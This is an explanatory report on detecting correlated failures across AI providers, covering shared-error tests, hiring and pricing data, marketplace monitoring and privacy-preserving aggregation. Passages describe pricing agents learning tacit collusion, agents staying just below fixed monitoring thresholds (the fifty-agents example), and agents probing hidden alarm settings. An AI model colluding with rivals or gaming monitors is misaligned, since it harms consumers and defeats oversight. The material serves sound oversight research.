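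Now that the reports are mostly accurate, a filter that removed AI-written ones would also remove real vulnerabilities. An Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner found one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's computer. Dismissing minor flaws doesn't work either. Confirmed vulnerabilities get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if curl refuses to issue an entry for a real vulnerability, someone can appeal and another organisation will issue it.

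The project also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The break delayed the next release by two weeks. Anyone who found an emergency had to wait until August to report it, unless they had a paid support contract. Reports were still arriving in large numbers when the form reopened.

In October curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time. This may improve the quality of each proposal, but like the library's limit, it doesn't restrict the number of contributors. From 26 October the project also made reports of low and medium severity public, so anyone can help assess them. Attackers can read them too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, and Stenberg sees no way to avoid this.

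Wikimedia's limits affected some of the people it most wants to help. About a third of the requests to its APIs, which programs use to fetch data, came from senders that didn't identify themselves. In March 2026, Wikimedia began introducing low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for identified senders, with exemptions for approved bots and clients it knows well, according to *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026).

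A volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years soon reported that two of his editing tools had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the foundation, replied that Wikimedia didn't want to break community tools but couldn't distinguish them from commercial scrapers. The tools should work if their users logged in, but someone had to rewrite them first. Users of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data, had similar trouble. In the forum discussion *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, one of them offered a patch to identify the software properly but thought errors would probably continue.

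Charging heavy users seems fairer, since they then pay for the servers they need. Wikimedia sells high-volume access and has agreements with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons*, an article in a policy journal, objects that such deals look like enclosure, the historical fencing-off of shared land for private gain.

The money can help pay for servers, but it comes only from companies willing to identify themselves. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore the site's rules, get around its limits and fake their identities.

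Sending curl a security report is free. The project paid for good reports until the end of January 2026, and ending the rewards removed one reason to send bad ones. The rewards did not return when curl went back to its old reporting site in March (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). The number of reports still kept rising, so money can't have been the only motive. A fee for each report might reduce the number, but it could also deter a volunteer who has found a serious flaw and has nothing to gain from reporting it.

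## Finding these failures from outside: tests, outcome records and market data

People outside the providers can look for cross-provider failures in four main ways. They can send the same cases to many systems, follow the same people from one decision-maker to the next, search market data for suspicious patterns, or monitor the platform where AI agents interact.

All four share a difficulty, which is that events can coincide because of a common cause unrelated to how the AI systems work. Three speech recognisers may fail on a recording because it is garbled, ten employers may reject someone who is a poor fit for all ten jobs, and five shops may raise their prices because their supplier did. To rule out such a cause, an investigator needs a comparison in which that cause is present but the suspected AI-related cause is absent.

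### Sending the same cases to many systems

This method needs a set of test cases, a rule for what counts as a failure and access to the systems. The tester writes or collects the cases, so no company has to hand over its records. The tester sends every case to every system and marks the answers. The tester then counts the cases on which all the systems fail and compares that count with the number expected if the systems failed independently.

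Suppose three screening tools each get 10% of 1,000 test applications wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect all three to fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the applications, or one. If the tester instead finds 20 joint failures, the true rate for applications like these is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. The probability of 20 or more under independence is less than one in a billion billion, and even the probability of five or more is only about 0.4%.

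The 20 joint failures are strong evidence that the errors aren't independent, but the cause is still unclear, because some applications may just be hard to judge. A tester has a big advantage over someone studying past decisions, because the tester can change the applications to look for the cause. If all 20 applicants have a long career gap, the tester can remove only the gap and send the applications again. If the tools now judge most of them correctly, the gap caused those errors.

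Tests of general-purpose models are cheap. Chen spent about $111 on model fees for the experiments that included the 67-model mathematics test. Marking the answers can be harder than collecting them. An early version of Chen's marking program misread wordy answers, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5. Such an error could make several systems appear to fail together when they had all answered correctly.

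Testers often report how strongly two systems' errors are correlated, but this number is easy to misread. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of cases. The most they could both be wrong on is 5%, which happens when the less accurate system also makes every mistake the better one makes. Even then, the correlation between their errors is only 0.69.

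A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee many fewer joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a statement as true. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. So it seems best to publish the count of joint failures itself, especially with three or more systems.

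#### Testing without an answer key

Testers often don't know the right answers, but they can sometimes still prove that two systems share an error. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one, even if the tester doesn't know which it is.

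In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true statement, so the tester can prove six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement. Its answers are consistent, so the tester can't distinguish it from a model that got both right.

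The method therefore gives a minimum, which is sometimes well below the true rate. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written answers, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. Half of the statements in such a test are false by design, so the 37% figure doesn't show how often models share errors in ordinary use. The check works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are also the models people are most likely to trust.

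A tester could check hiring tools for shared errors by asking whether Ana is better qualified than Ben, and then whether Ben is better qualified than Ana. If tools from two vendors answered yes to both questions, they would share at least one error, even if nobody could agree on who was better qualified.

#### When a test misleads

Test cases may not resemble real ones. Suppose three tools wrongly reject everyone with a long career gap and otherwise rarely fail together. If 2% of test applicants but 10% of real applicants have such a gap, the measured joint failure rate will be about 2% when the real rate is about 10%. A tester who knows the true share can correct the estimate by giving those cases more weight, but weighting can't help if the test includes nobody with a long career gap.

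Even if a tester finds no joint failures in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million.

The tester also has to choose which systems to compare, because there may be too many combinations to try them all. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* estimates how differently two models were made, then checks the estimates against failures on separate tests. Producing the estimates requires no test questions or right answers. A tester could use the estimates to decide which groups of models to examine first, but they can't replace a count of actual failures.

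Fixed test cases don't work for systems that react to each other, such as pricing agents. Reid and colleagues propose a shared test market where several companies enter their own agents and can all see the results. Where no such market exists, a company can test its agent against imitation rivals. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable because the results depend on the company's guesses about how its rivals' agents work.

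### Following the same people

To find out how many real people a group of systems has failed, an investigator needs outcome records, because tests can't show this. Each job application needs a record with its date, employer, outcome and an applicant identifier that stays the same across employers. The investigator groups the records by person, selects people who made the same number of applications and checks whether more of them were rejected every time than chance would explain.

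Few organisations hold such records, because each employer and vendor sees only some of a person's applications. An investigator could ask applicants for their own results, but would probably hear mostly from people with a grievance.

The pymetrics data were available because the company agreed to share its records with a university. Bommasani and colleagues published the agreement with their study. The company supplied anonymous applicant IDs, scores, job codes and the demographic details applicants gave. The university had to encrypt the data, log who used them, make no attempt to identify anyone and delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement's end. The company had 30 days to review the results before publication, but could ask the university to remove only confidential company information.

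These terms allowed the researchers to publish evidence of adverse impact that the vendor's own analysis had missed. But they barred the researchers from sharing the data, and access ended on 31 December 2025. Anyone who wants to check the findings against the original records needs a new agreement with the company.

Bommasani and colleagues know of no workable way to get similar data from other vendors, and they worry that their own findings will make companies less willing to share. They suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases, and that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires such researcher access from online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

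#### Mistakes in linking

Linking records takes judgement. To compare pymetrics with the earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications, Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which résumés belonged to the same invented person. They matched 11 details, including name, age group and club memberships, but ignored the home address because the original researchers had picked one near each job.

With real people, a missing record can create a false alarm. Someone with nine rejections and one offer will seem to have been rejected everywhere if the record of the offer is missing. If an investigator finds each record 95% of the time, only about 60% of people with ten applications will have a complete history. An investigator who matches records too loosely can miss a real failure, because a person rejected everywhere may share a name with someone who got an offer.

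#### Weak applicants or shared systems?

The common cause to worry about here is the quality of the applicants, which the pymetrics records don't measure.

An employer that changes vendors could help show whether sharing a vendor leads employers to reject the same people. Suppose two employers use the same vendor and reject many of the same applicants, and then one of them switches. The overlap should shrink after the switch if the shared vendor caused it, and stay about the same if those applicants were simply weak. An overlap that persists is harder to interpret, because the new vendor's system may make the same mistakes as the old one's.

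### Searching market data

When pricing agents react to one another, the harm shows up in prices, which are easier to collect than hiring outcomes. An investigator needs each seller's prices and when they changed. Data on sales, costs and when sellers adopted pricing agents also help. Marketplaces hold the prices and sales on their own sites, and anyone can record the prices on a public web page. Costs and adoption dates are usually private.

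Investigators can search these data for three patterns. The simplest is rigid prices, which hardly move even when costs or demand change. A common measure of rigidity is the standard deviation of a price divided by its average. It would be zero in the four simulated markets where Gemini agents never changed their price from $3.00. But shops also keep prices steady because frequent changes annoy customers.

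Sellers may also change their prices in parallel. Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces look for this, for sequences of bids that reinforce one another, and for supposedly independent sellers whose supply or demand responds in the same way.

The most informative pattern is probably a lasting rise in margins after rivals adopt pricing agents, as in the German petrol study. Finding it requires data from before the adoption. If agents have set prices since the market opened, the data may show no such rise.

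#### How a shared cost looks like coordination

The standard simulated market from the pricing experiments shows the problem. Two sellers each have a cost of $1.00, and the competitive price is about $1.47. If a supplier raises both sellers' cost to $1.10, the competitive price rises to about $1.56. Sellers who compete as hard as they can will therefore both raise their prices by about 9 cents, perhaps on the same day.

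Two sellers whose cost stays at $1.00 could make the same price increase by learning not to undercut each other. Someone who saw only the prices couldn't tell the two cases apart, but the margins would differ. Each seller's margin falls from 47 cents to 46 if the cost rises, and grows to 56 cents if it doesn't.

When costs are unknown, an investigator can look for other differences.

| Comparison | If a shared cost rose | If agents are keeping prices high |
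|---|---|---|
| Price minus cost | Changes little | Grows |
| A similar market with the same suppliers but no pricing agents | Prices rise there too | Prices rise less there, or not at all |
| Timing | The rise follows the change in cost | The rise follows adoption by competing sellers |
| After the cost falls again | Prices come back down | Prices stay up or fall less |

Suppose a kettle's wholesale price rises from $20 to $24. Its retail price rises from $40 to $46 on a website where most sellers use pricing agents, and from $40 to $44 on a similar website where people set the prices. The comparison suggests that the higher cost explains $4 of the $6 increase on the first website, which leaves $2 to investigate. The investigator doesn't need to know the wholesale price, as long as sellers on both websites pay the same one.

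None of these comparisons is conclusive. Sellers who adopt agents may differ from those who don't, and demand might have grown on only one of the websites. Prices can also be slow to fall in ordinary competitive markets. The case is stronger if the same change appears in many places where sellers adopted agents at different times, because a single cost increase would be unlikely to explain all of those changes.

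#### Why a screen can't prove collusion

Even a good screen will produce many false alarms if it covers enough products. Suppose a marketplace sells 100,000 products and pricing agents are colluding on 200 of them. A screen that catches 80% of the collusion will find 160 cases. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other products, it will flag another 998. Only about one flagged product in seven would then be a real case, so it would be unfair to penalise sellers based on the screen alone. The screen would still be useful, because checking 1,158 products is much more practical than checking 100,000.

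### Monitoring the place where agents meet

A marketplace operator can do more than an outside researcher because it can watch every move as it happens and intervene. Most of the work on this method consists of proposals, which nobody has yet tested in a large market of AI agents.

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical marketplace where several large businesses sell the same kinds of goods. Each business tells its sales agent to maximise profit margin, and the marketplace's terms forbid collusion. The agents learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level without any messages between sellers for an investigator to find.

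In the version where the marketplace is prepared, someone monitoring the agents' written reasoning spots what they have learned. The businesses must then inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If this check fails, the marketplace's own monitoring detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved.

Both safeguards look weaker than the example suggests. In Lee and Park's experiments, an agent's honesty about its reasoning didn't indicate whether it colluded. Automatic suspension for matching price rises would also punish every seller who passed on the same increase in costs. A marketplace would do better to make the cost comparisons before it suspends anyone.

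A marketplace could also run an experiment in which it picks half of its products at random and gives sellers of those products their rivals' prices a day late. A rise in suppliers' costs would affect both halves about equally. If prices fell only in the delayed half, the agents' reactions to one another were probably helping to keep them high. In Bichler and colleagues' simulated market, hiding the rival's price removed about half of the price increase, so the effect might be large enough to detect. The experiment would fail if the agents looked up current prices the way shoppers do.

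Monitoring can also detect instability. Reid and colleagues imagine many customers whose AI agents shop for insurance or electricity. When one company lowers its price slightly, the agents all switch to it. The company raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. A marketplace could track how many customers switch at once and delay transactions when the number jumps.

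#### Alarms that agents learn to avoid

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller monitoring system for markets of AI agents. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together become as capable as a single very advanced AI. But much of what they propose would also help detect cross-provider failures.

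In this design, every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legally identified owner, and a tamper-proof ledger records its transactions and decisions. Software tracks warning signs such as a rapid rise in the number of transactions or one group of agents taking most of a shared resource. It also maps who trades with whom, which could reveal goods being traded in a circle or a cluster of supposedly independent sellers fixing prices.

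When a warning sign passes a limit, the market responds in stages. It might start by charging certain agents more for each transaction or limiting how often they can act. In a serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity. After an incident, investigators would use standard logs of prompts, tool calls and the state of the market to work out what happened.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they want the triggers to be hidden and to change over time, as in a financial audit. For example, if a market slows down every agent that makes more than 1,000 trades a minute, fifty agents can each make 990 trades, or 49,500 in total, without being slowed down. The market should therefore also limit the total number of trades.

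If the triggers for suspension are hidden, an honest business can't be sure of avoiding them and will find a suspension hard to challenge. A marketplace could reduce the problem by publishing which conduct it forbids and keeping only the exact alarm settings secret. Agents may still discover those settings by trial and error, much as the agents in Garra's pricing simulation adjusted to a penalty they hadn't been told about.

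The identity requirement matters because the number of accounts can be misleading. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, according to Reid and colleagues. If 50 accounts raise their prices together, the problem is different when one company owns them all than when each belongs to a separate company. To establish a cross-provider failure, the investigator also needs to know which provider's model each agent used.

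Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need to be developed. They also assume a controlled market, separated from the open internet and real financial systems, where someone can decide who takes part. An ordinary online shop has much less control over the agents that visit it.

### Seeing where agents can act

Regulators can monitor markets more easily if they know in advance which ones agents are about to enter. One way to find out is to count the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support it. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, for instance to search for tickets, edit a file or send cryptocurrency.

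Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and an online directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. A language model helped to narrow these to 19,388 real servers with 177,436 tools. The same model sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. Stein calls the last group action tools. Human experts agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

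| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers that show signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

These counts can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The UK AI Security Institute, where Stein works, has developed the monitoring with the Bank of England, which could use it to choose which firms to question about agents that make payments.

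The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payments therefore don't seem to have been an unusually fast-growing use, though there are now enough payment servers to deserve attention. Software development still accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of the downloads.

The figures measure what developers install rather than what agents do. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool, and a developer who sets up a new computer every day may download the same tool each time. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and the study doesn't cover companies' private tools. The location data come from a service used mainly in the West, so the study may overstate the United States' share of downloads, which it puts at about half.

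General-purpose tools, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, are a growing problem for this method. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but an agent could use a web browser to read the news, buy a kettle or sell shares. Stein expects tracking downloads to become less informative if this trend continues, and useless if agents start to build their own tools as needed. The download figures also don't show which provider's model an agent uses, so they can suggest where to look for cross-provider failures but can't reveal one.

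### How the four methods compare

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Ability to identify a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test cases for many systems | Days, and possible before anyone is harmed | Any system the tester can use, but only the cases in the test | Good, because the tester can change one detail at a time |
| Same people across decision-makers | Usually months or years | Real decisions, but usually from one vendor's clients | Weak without a measure of applicant quality or a change of vendor |
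| Market data | Days for a first screen, often months for a proper comparison | A whole market if prices are public | Moderate with cost data, adoption dates and a similar market |
| Monitoring a marketplace | Minutes for an alarm, longer for an experiment | Everything on one platform, but nothing elsewhere | Potentially good if the platform experiments, but largely untested |

A fast alarm may still leave a long investigation, as it did after the flash crash of 2010.

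For screening tools, tests are a sensible first step because they are cheap and can point to a particular group. If three vendors' tools all reject test applicants with a career gap, a regulator has a specific reason to ask those vendors for their records on real applicants with one. For pricing agents, the sensible first step is to look at public prices. The marketplace can then use its own data to check whether costs explain any pattern in them.

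## Combining providers' records without revealing them

Some AI failures show up only in the combined records of competing providers. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute results from several companies' records without any company handing over its own. The evidence that these methods would work for AI providers comes mostly from mathematical proofs and simulations.

### What companies may share

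Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, hiring vendors can match their applicants' records only if each vendor has a legal basis, such as the applicants' consent, and doesn't reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Data on race or health need a further exception. The EU AI Act has one for finding bias in high-risk systems, but a company that uses it can't pass the data to others. The GDPR doesn't cover totals from which nobody can identify a person, but it still covers records in which codes replace names if someone can reasonably link the codes back to people. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy methods, lists the GDPR among the laws that make it harder for companies to share data directly.

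Trade secret law protects a company against theft and misuse of its secrets, so it doesn't stop the company from sharing them. But in the EU and the US, the protection lasts only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A vendor can share its rejection figures under a confidentiality agreement but may lose protection if it publishes them. Its contracts with employers may also forbid it from sharing the figures.

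Competition law is strictest about prices. Competitors in the EU who tell each other their planned prices can break the law even if nobody shows that customers paid more. Old or heavily aggregated figures are usually safer, because they reveal little about what any one company will do next. US antitrust agencies used to consider a health care survey normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and every published figure combined data from at least five contributors, none of them supplying more than 25%. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it still gives an idea of which kinds of sharing are risky.

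So much depends on who learns what, and cryptography can control that quite precisely.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Suppose providers A, B and C want to know how many of their clients sold a certain share in the past hour. The counts are 40, 70 and 10, and no provider wants to reveal its own. With secure aggregation, each pair of providers privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 999. One adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it.

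| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret count | 40 | 70 | 10 | 120 |
| Random number agreed by A and B | +612 | −612 | | 0 |
| Random number agreed by A and C | +305 | | −305 | 0 |
| Random number agreed by B and C | | +148 | −148 | 0 |
| Result | 957 | −394 | −443 | 120 |
| Number each provider reveals | 957 | 606 | 557 | 2,120 |

The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so −394 becomes 606 and the final 2,120 becomes 120. The random numbers, or masks, add up to zero, so they don't affect the total. Nobody can learn anything about B's count from 606 alone, because every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely whatever that count was.

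If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the other two numbers add up to 563 instead of 110, because they still contain the masks that A and B agreed with C. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes the usual repair. Each participant splits its secret key among the others in advance. If one drops out, the others can combine their pieces of its key to work out its masks and remove them.

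If C was only slow, its number may arrive after the others have worked out its masks, and whoever runs the calculation could then read C's count. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the standard protocol prevents this by having each participant add another random number that is entirely its own.

A could still work out from the repaired total of 110 that B's count was 70. With so few providers, it would be better to publish nothing when one drops out.

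### What a total can give away

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed this kind of calculation for banks. Before 2010, even AIG and Lehman Brothers, two firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis, had no duty under US law to tell any regulator how much they had borrowed relative to their capital. Financial firms guard such figures because they have traditionally protected their methods through secrecy rather than patents.

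Abbe and colleagues illustrated the method with 24 years of public figures on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The numbers the banks would exchange looked like noise, but their sum matched the true total in every quarter. The calculation takes two rounds of messages and very little computing. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies the same idea to industrial plants, whose coordinator needs to know their combined demand but not each plant's activity.

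Banks could also measure how concentrated a risk is by running the method twice, once to sum their numbers and once to sum the squares of those numbers. For the three providers, the sum is 120 and the sum of squares is 1,600 + 4,900 + 100 = 6,600. The concentration index is 6,600 ÷ 120², or about 0.46. An index of 1 would mean that one provider had all the sales.

With three participants, one can reverse-engineer such measures to learn about the others, though Abbe and colleagues write that nobody can learn about individual firms this way. A can subtract its own 40 from the sum and its own 1,600 from the sum of squares. The other two counts must then add up to 80 and their squares to 5,000, and only 70 and 10 fit. The two published results revealed these counts, even though the method itself revealed nothing. With dozens of participants, this kind of subtraction would reveal far less.

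Repeated totals are risky too. If the total number of sellers falls from 120 to 119 after one client leaves, that client was a seller. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) makes the general point that secure aggregation puts no overall limit on what someone can learn by comparing results over time.

Differential privacy supplies such a limit by adding random noise to each published total. Adding or removing one person's data can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the limit. That factor is about 1.6 when ε is 0.5 and about 55 when ε is 4, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

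This protection makes totals less accurate. If each person adds at most 1 to a total, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε, or 2.8 when ε is 0.5. An error of that size hardly matters for a total of 120, but it could badly distort a count of 12 rejected applicants from a small minority.

Publishing totals more often requires more noise. If the providers want the same protection for 100 daily totals together, the simplest approach is to give each day a hundredth of the ε. The noise in each total then has a standard deviation of about 280, which would swamp a total of 120. Better methods need less noise, and the amount grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

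This noise is also only large enough to hide one person. It wouldn't stop A from working out roughly what B had sold.

### Measuring whether AI advisers trade together

The statistics needed to detect synchronised selling are sums, as Kohli shows in the study that simulated market losses from AI investment advisers. The effective number of independent advisers, which came to about two, doesn't require anyone to compare clients' trades directly. Each platform rescales each client's daily trades so that their typical size is 1, counts purchases as positive and sales as negative, and adds them up. Secure aggregation combines the platforms' sums. Then

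effective number = (number of clients)² ÷ average of the squared daily totals

If 1,000 clients trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, leaving a total that is typically about 32 in either direction. The squared total then averages about 1,000, and the effective number is 1,000. If all the clients trade alike, the total is typically about 1,000 in either direction and the effective number is 1. An average squared total of 500,000 gives an effective number of 2.

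Kohli added enough noise to protect each client over 1,260 daily releases, or five years of trading. With ε at 0.5, the median error was 0.2% for 100,000 clients and 0.002% for 10 million. The error falls because a shared movement grows with the number of clients, while the noise needed to hide one client stays the same.

The limited number of trading days causes more error than the privacy noise, though. By Kohli's approximation, an estimate from T days has a random error of about √(2 ÷ T) even with no added noise. That is 4% for five years of data but 31% for a month of 21 trading days. A regulator could therefore measure how alike the advisers usually are, but would be slow to notice that they had recently become more alike.

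The daily cap on advisers' trading needs only each day's total, so it can react faster. Kohli tested whether the cap would still work with noisy totals.

| Clients | ε | Change in the worst losses | Extra days with the cap active, per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total, no noise | – | −41% | – |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | −24% | 23.4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | −39% | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | −42% | −1.0 |
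| 10 million | 0.5 | −41% | 0.0 |

With only 100,000 clients and strong privacy, the noise often triggered the cap on ordinary days, but privacy had almost no downside when there were a million or more clients.

In this design the regulator sees the total and tells the platforms only whether the cap applies. That seems wise, because speculators could profit from knowing that AI advisers had started to sell. But these results come from simulated trades, and they depend on the cryptography working as designed and on platforms not colluding with whoever runs the calculation.

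### Matching people without exchanging lists

Counting the people rejected by every vendor requires matching individuals across the vendors' records, because totals don't show the overlap. In the ten-candidate example of the failure matrix, the three firms' rejections add up to six whether they reject the same two people or six different ones.

Private set intersection finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives a simple version for lists with one entry each, as when vendor A has rejected only applicant 52 and vendor B only applicant 47.

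1. A encrypts 52 in a way that lets B do arithmetic on the number without being able to read it, and sends it to B.
2. B subtracts 47, multiplies the result by a secret random number, say 31, and sends it back, still encrypted.
3. A decrypts the answer. Zero would mean that the two applicants are the same person. Here the answer is 5 × 31 = 155, so they aren't.

In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, so A can't learn anything about 47 by factoring the answer. B learns nothing about A's applicant because it handles only encrypted numbers.

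Other versions work on long lists, include more than two parties or reveal only how many entries match. An investigator needs only counts to measure systemic failure. With three vendors, the investigator would count the people who applied through all of them, then how many of those people all three rejected. The investigator also needs each vendor's rejection rate among these shared applicants for a fair baseline, because they may be stronger or weaker than the vendor's other applicants.

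*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a method that could find job applicants whom most vendors reject, such as nine out of ten. But it tells one vendor which applicants on its own list were rejected by enough of the others, and which vendors rejected them. A vendor that learned eight rivals had also rejected an applicant might then trust its own low score even more. A method that reveals only the number of widely rejected applicants would be safer for hiring.

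#### The trouble with a common identifier

All of this works only if every vendor identifies Ana the same way. If she uses two email addresses, the match fails. If each of three vendors records the agreed identifier correctly 95% of the time, the count will include only about 86% of the people all three rejected.

A permanent identifier shared across the industry would match people's records better, but would also make it easy to compile anyone's full history of rejections. An employer might refuse to consider people with many rejections, which would create the harm that the investigation was meant to find. A leak at one vendor would also let outsiders link a person's records at all the others.

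Scrambling email addresses into codes with a public formula offers little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can apply the formula and compare the results. A vendor could also add people to its list who never applied, to find out whether a rival had rejected them. A more cautious design would create the codes with a secret key used for only one study, and the keyholder would destroy the key afterwards. An independent body would also need to check each vendor's list against that vendor's real records.

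### Tracing what agents did

When AI agents react to each other, an investigator needs the order of events more than a total. In the earlier example of five advisory systems, each log recorded only the fall in price as the reason for selling. If every order carried an agent identifier, an exact time and a reference to the price that triggered it, an investigator could join the logs and see that A's sale came just before the fall that triggered B's sale. The records would also need to name each agent's provider and the person or company it acted for. Even then, the order wouldn't prove that A caused B's sale, and clocks that differed by a second could reverse the apparent order of fast trades.

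Parts of such a system exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent's operator publishes a key at a web address and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. A website can then check that whoever sent the request holds the secret key that matches the published one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests in a similar way. If every agent had done so, Wikimedia might have needed minutes rather than months to connect the traffic during its outage to OpenAI.

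Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Signing is optional, and an operator can drop one web address and start again under another. The draft also gives websites no way to share what they think of an agent. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group rules out tracking particular bots, identifying the people behind them and covering the interfaces that agents use with each other. The group planned to submit the standards for final review in April 2026, but the September version was still a working draft.

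Some engineers would prefer agents to be less identifiable. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for websites to limit agents' requests without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect the privacy of people who use agents and could still prevent some overloads, but it would give investigators much less to trace.

Companies' internal records are often too coarse to combine. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the log which one acted. The paper also finds that no standard lets anyone verify a whole chain of delegation, as when a user's assistant hands part of a task to another company's agent.

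Official work on identifying AI agents is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still asking what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should change from task to task, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified way to identify AI agents across its own agencies.

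Traces that cross company boundaries are newer still. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a session on delegation and traceability at the IETF's latest meeting. The IETF holds sessions of this kind before deciding whether to start work on a standard. In August the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard that uses a computer's hardware to authenticate records of what an agent did (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). TRACE could make a log harder to fake, but each company would still have to decide whether to let anyone combine its log with others.

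### Refusing, lying and staying out

A provider has good reasons not to take part. Joining costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. The result might also show that its system contributed to a harm nobody had noticed, which could lead to lawsuits.

A provider could also join and submit false numbers. If B reports 0 sales instead of 70, the total falls from 120 to 50, and the others can't see that B lied because the method hides B's number. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes the same weakness when companies train a model together, where a participant can submit false values that are hard for the others to detect. Automatic checks could reject an impossible number, such as −500, but 0 is a possible sales figure.

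Abbe and colleagues answer that firms lie mainly to protect their secrets, so a method that keeps those secrets safe removes the main motive for lying. This is convincing when the statistic only informs people, but less so when a high total leads to a cap on everyone's trading, because a provider could help avoid the cap by under-reporting its clients' sales. Abbe and colleagues accept that their method would still need random inspections of the inputs and penalties.

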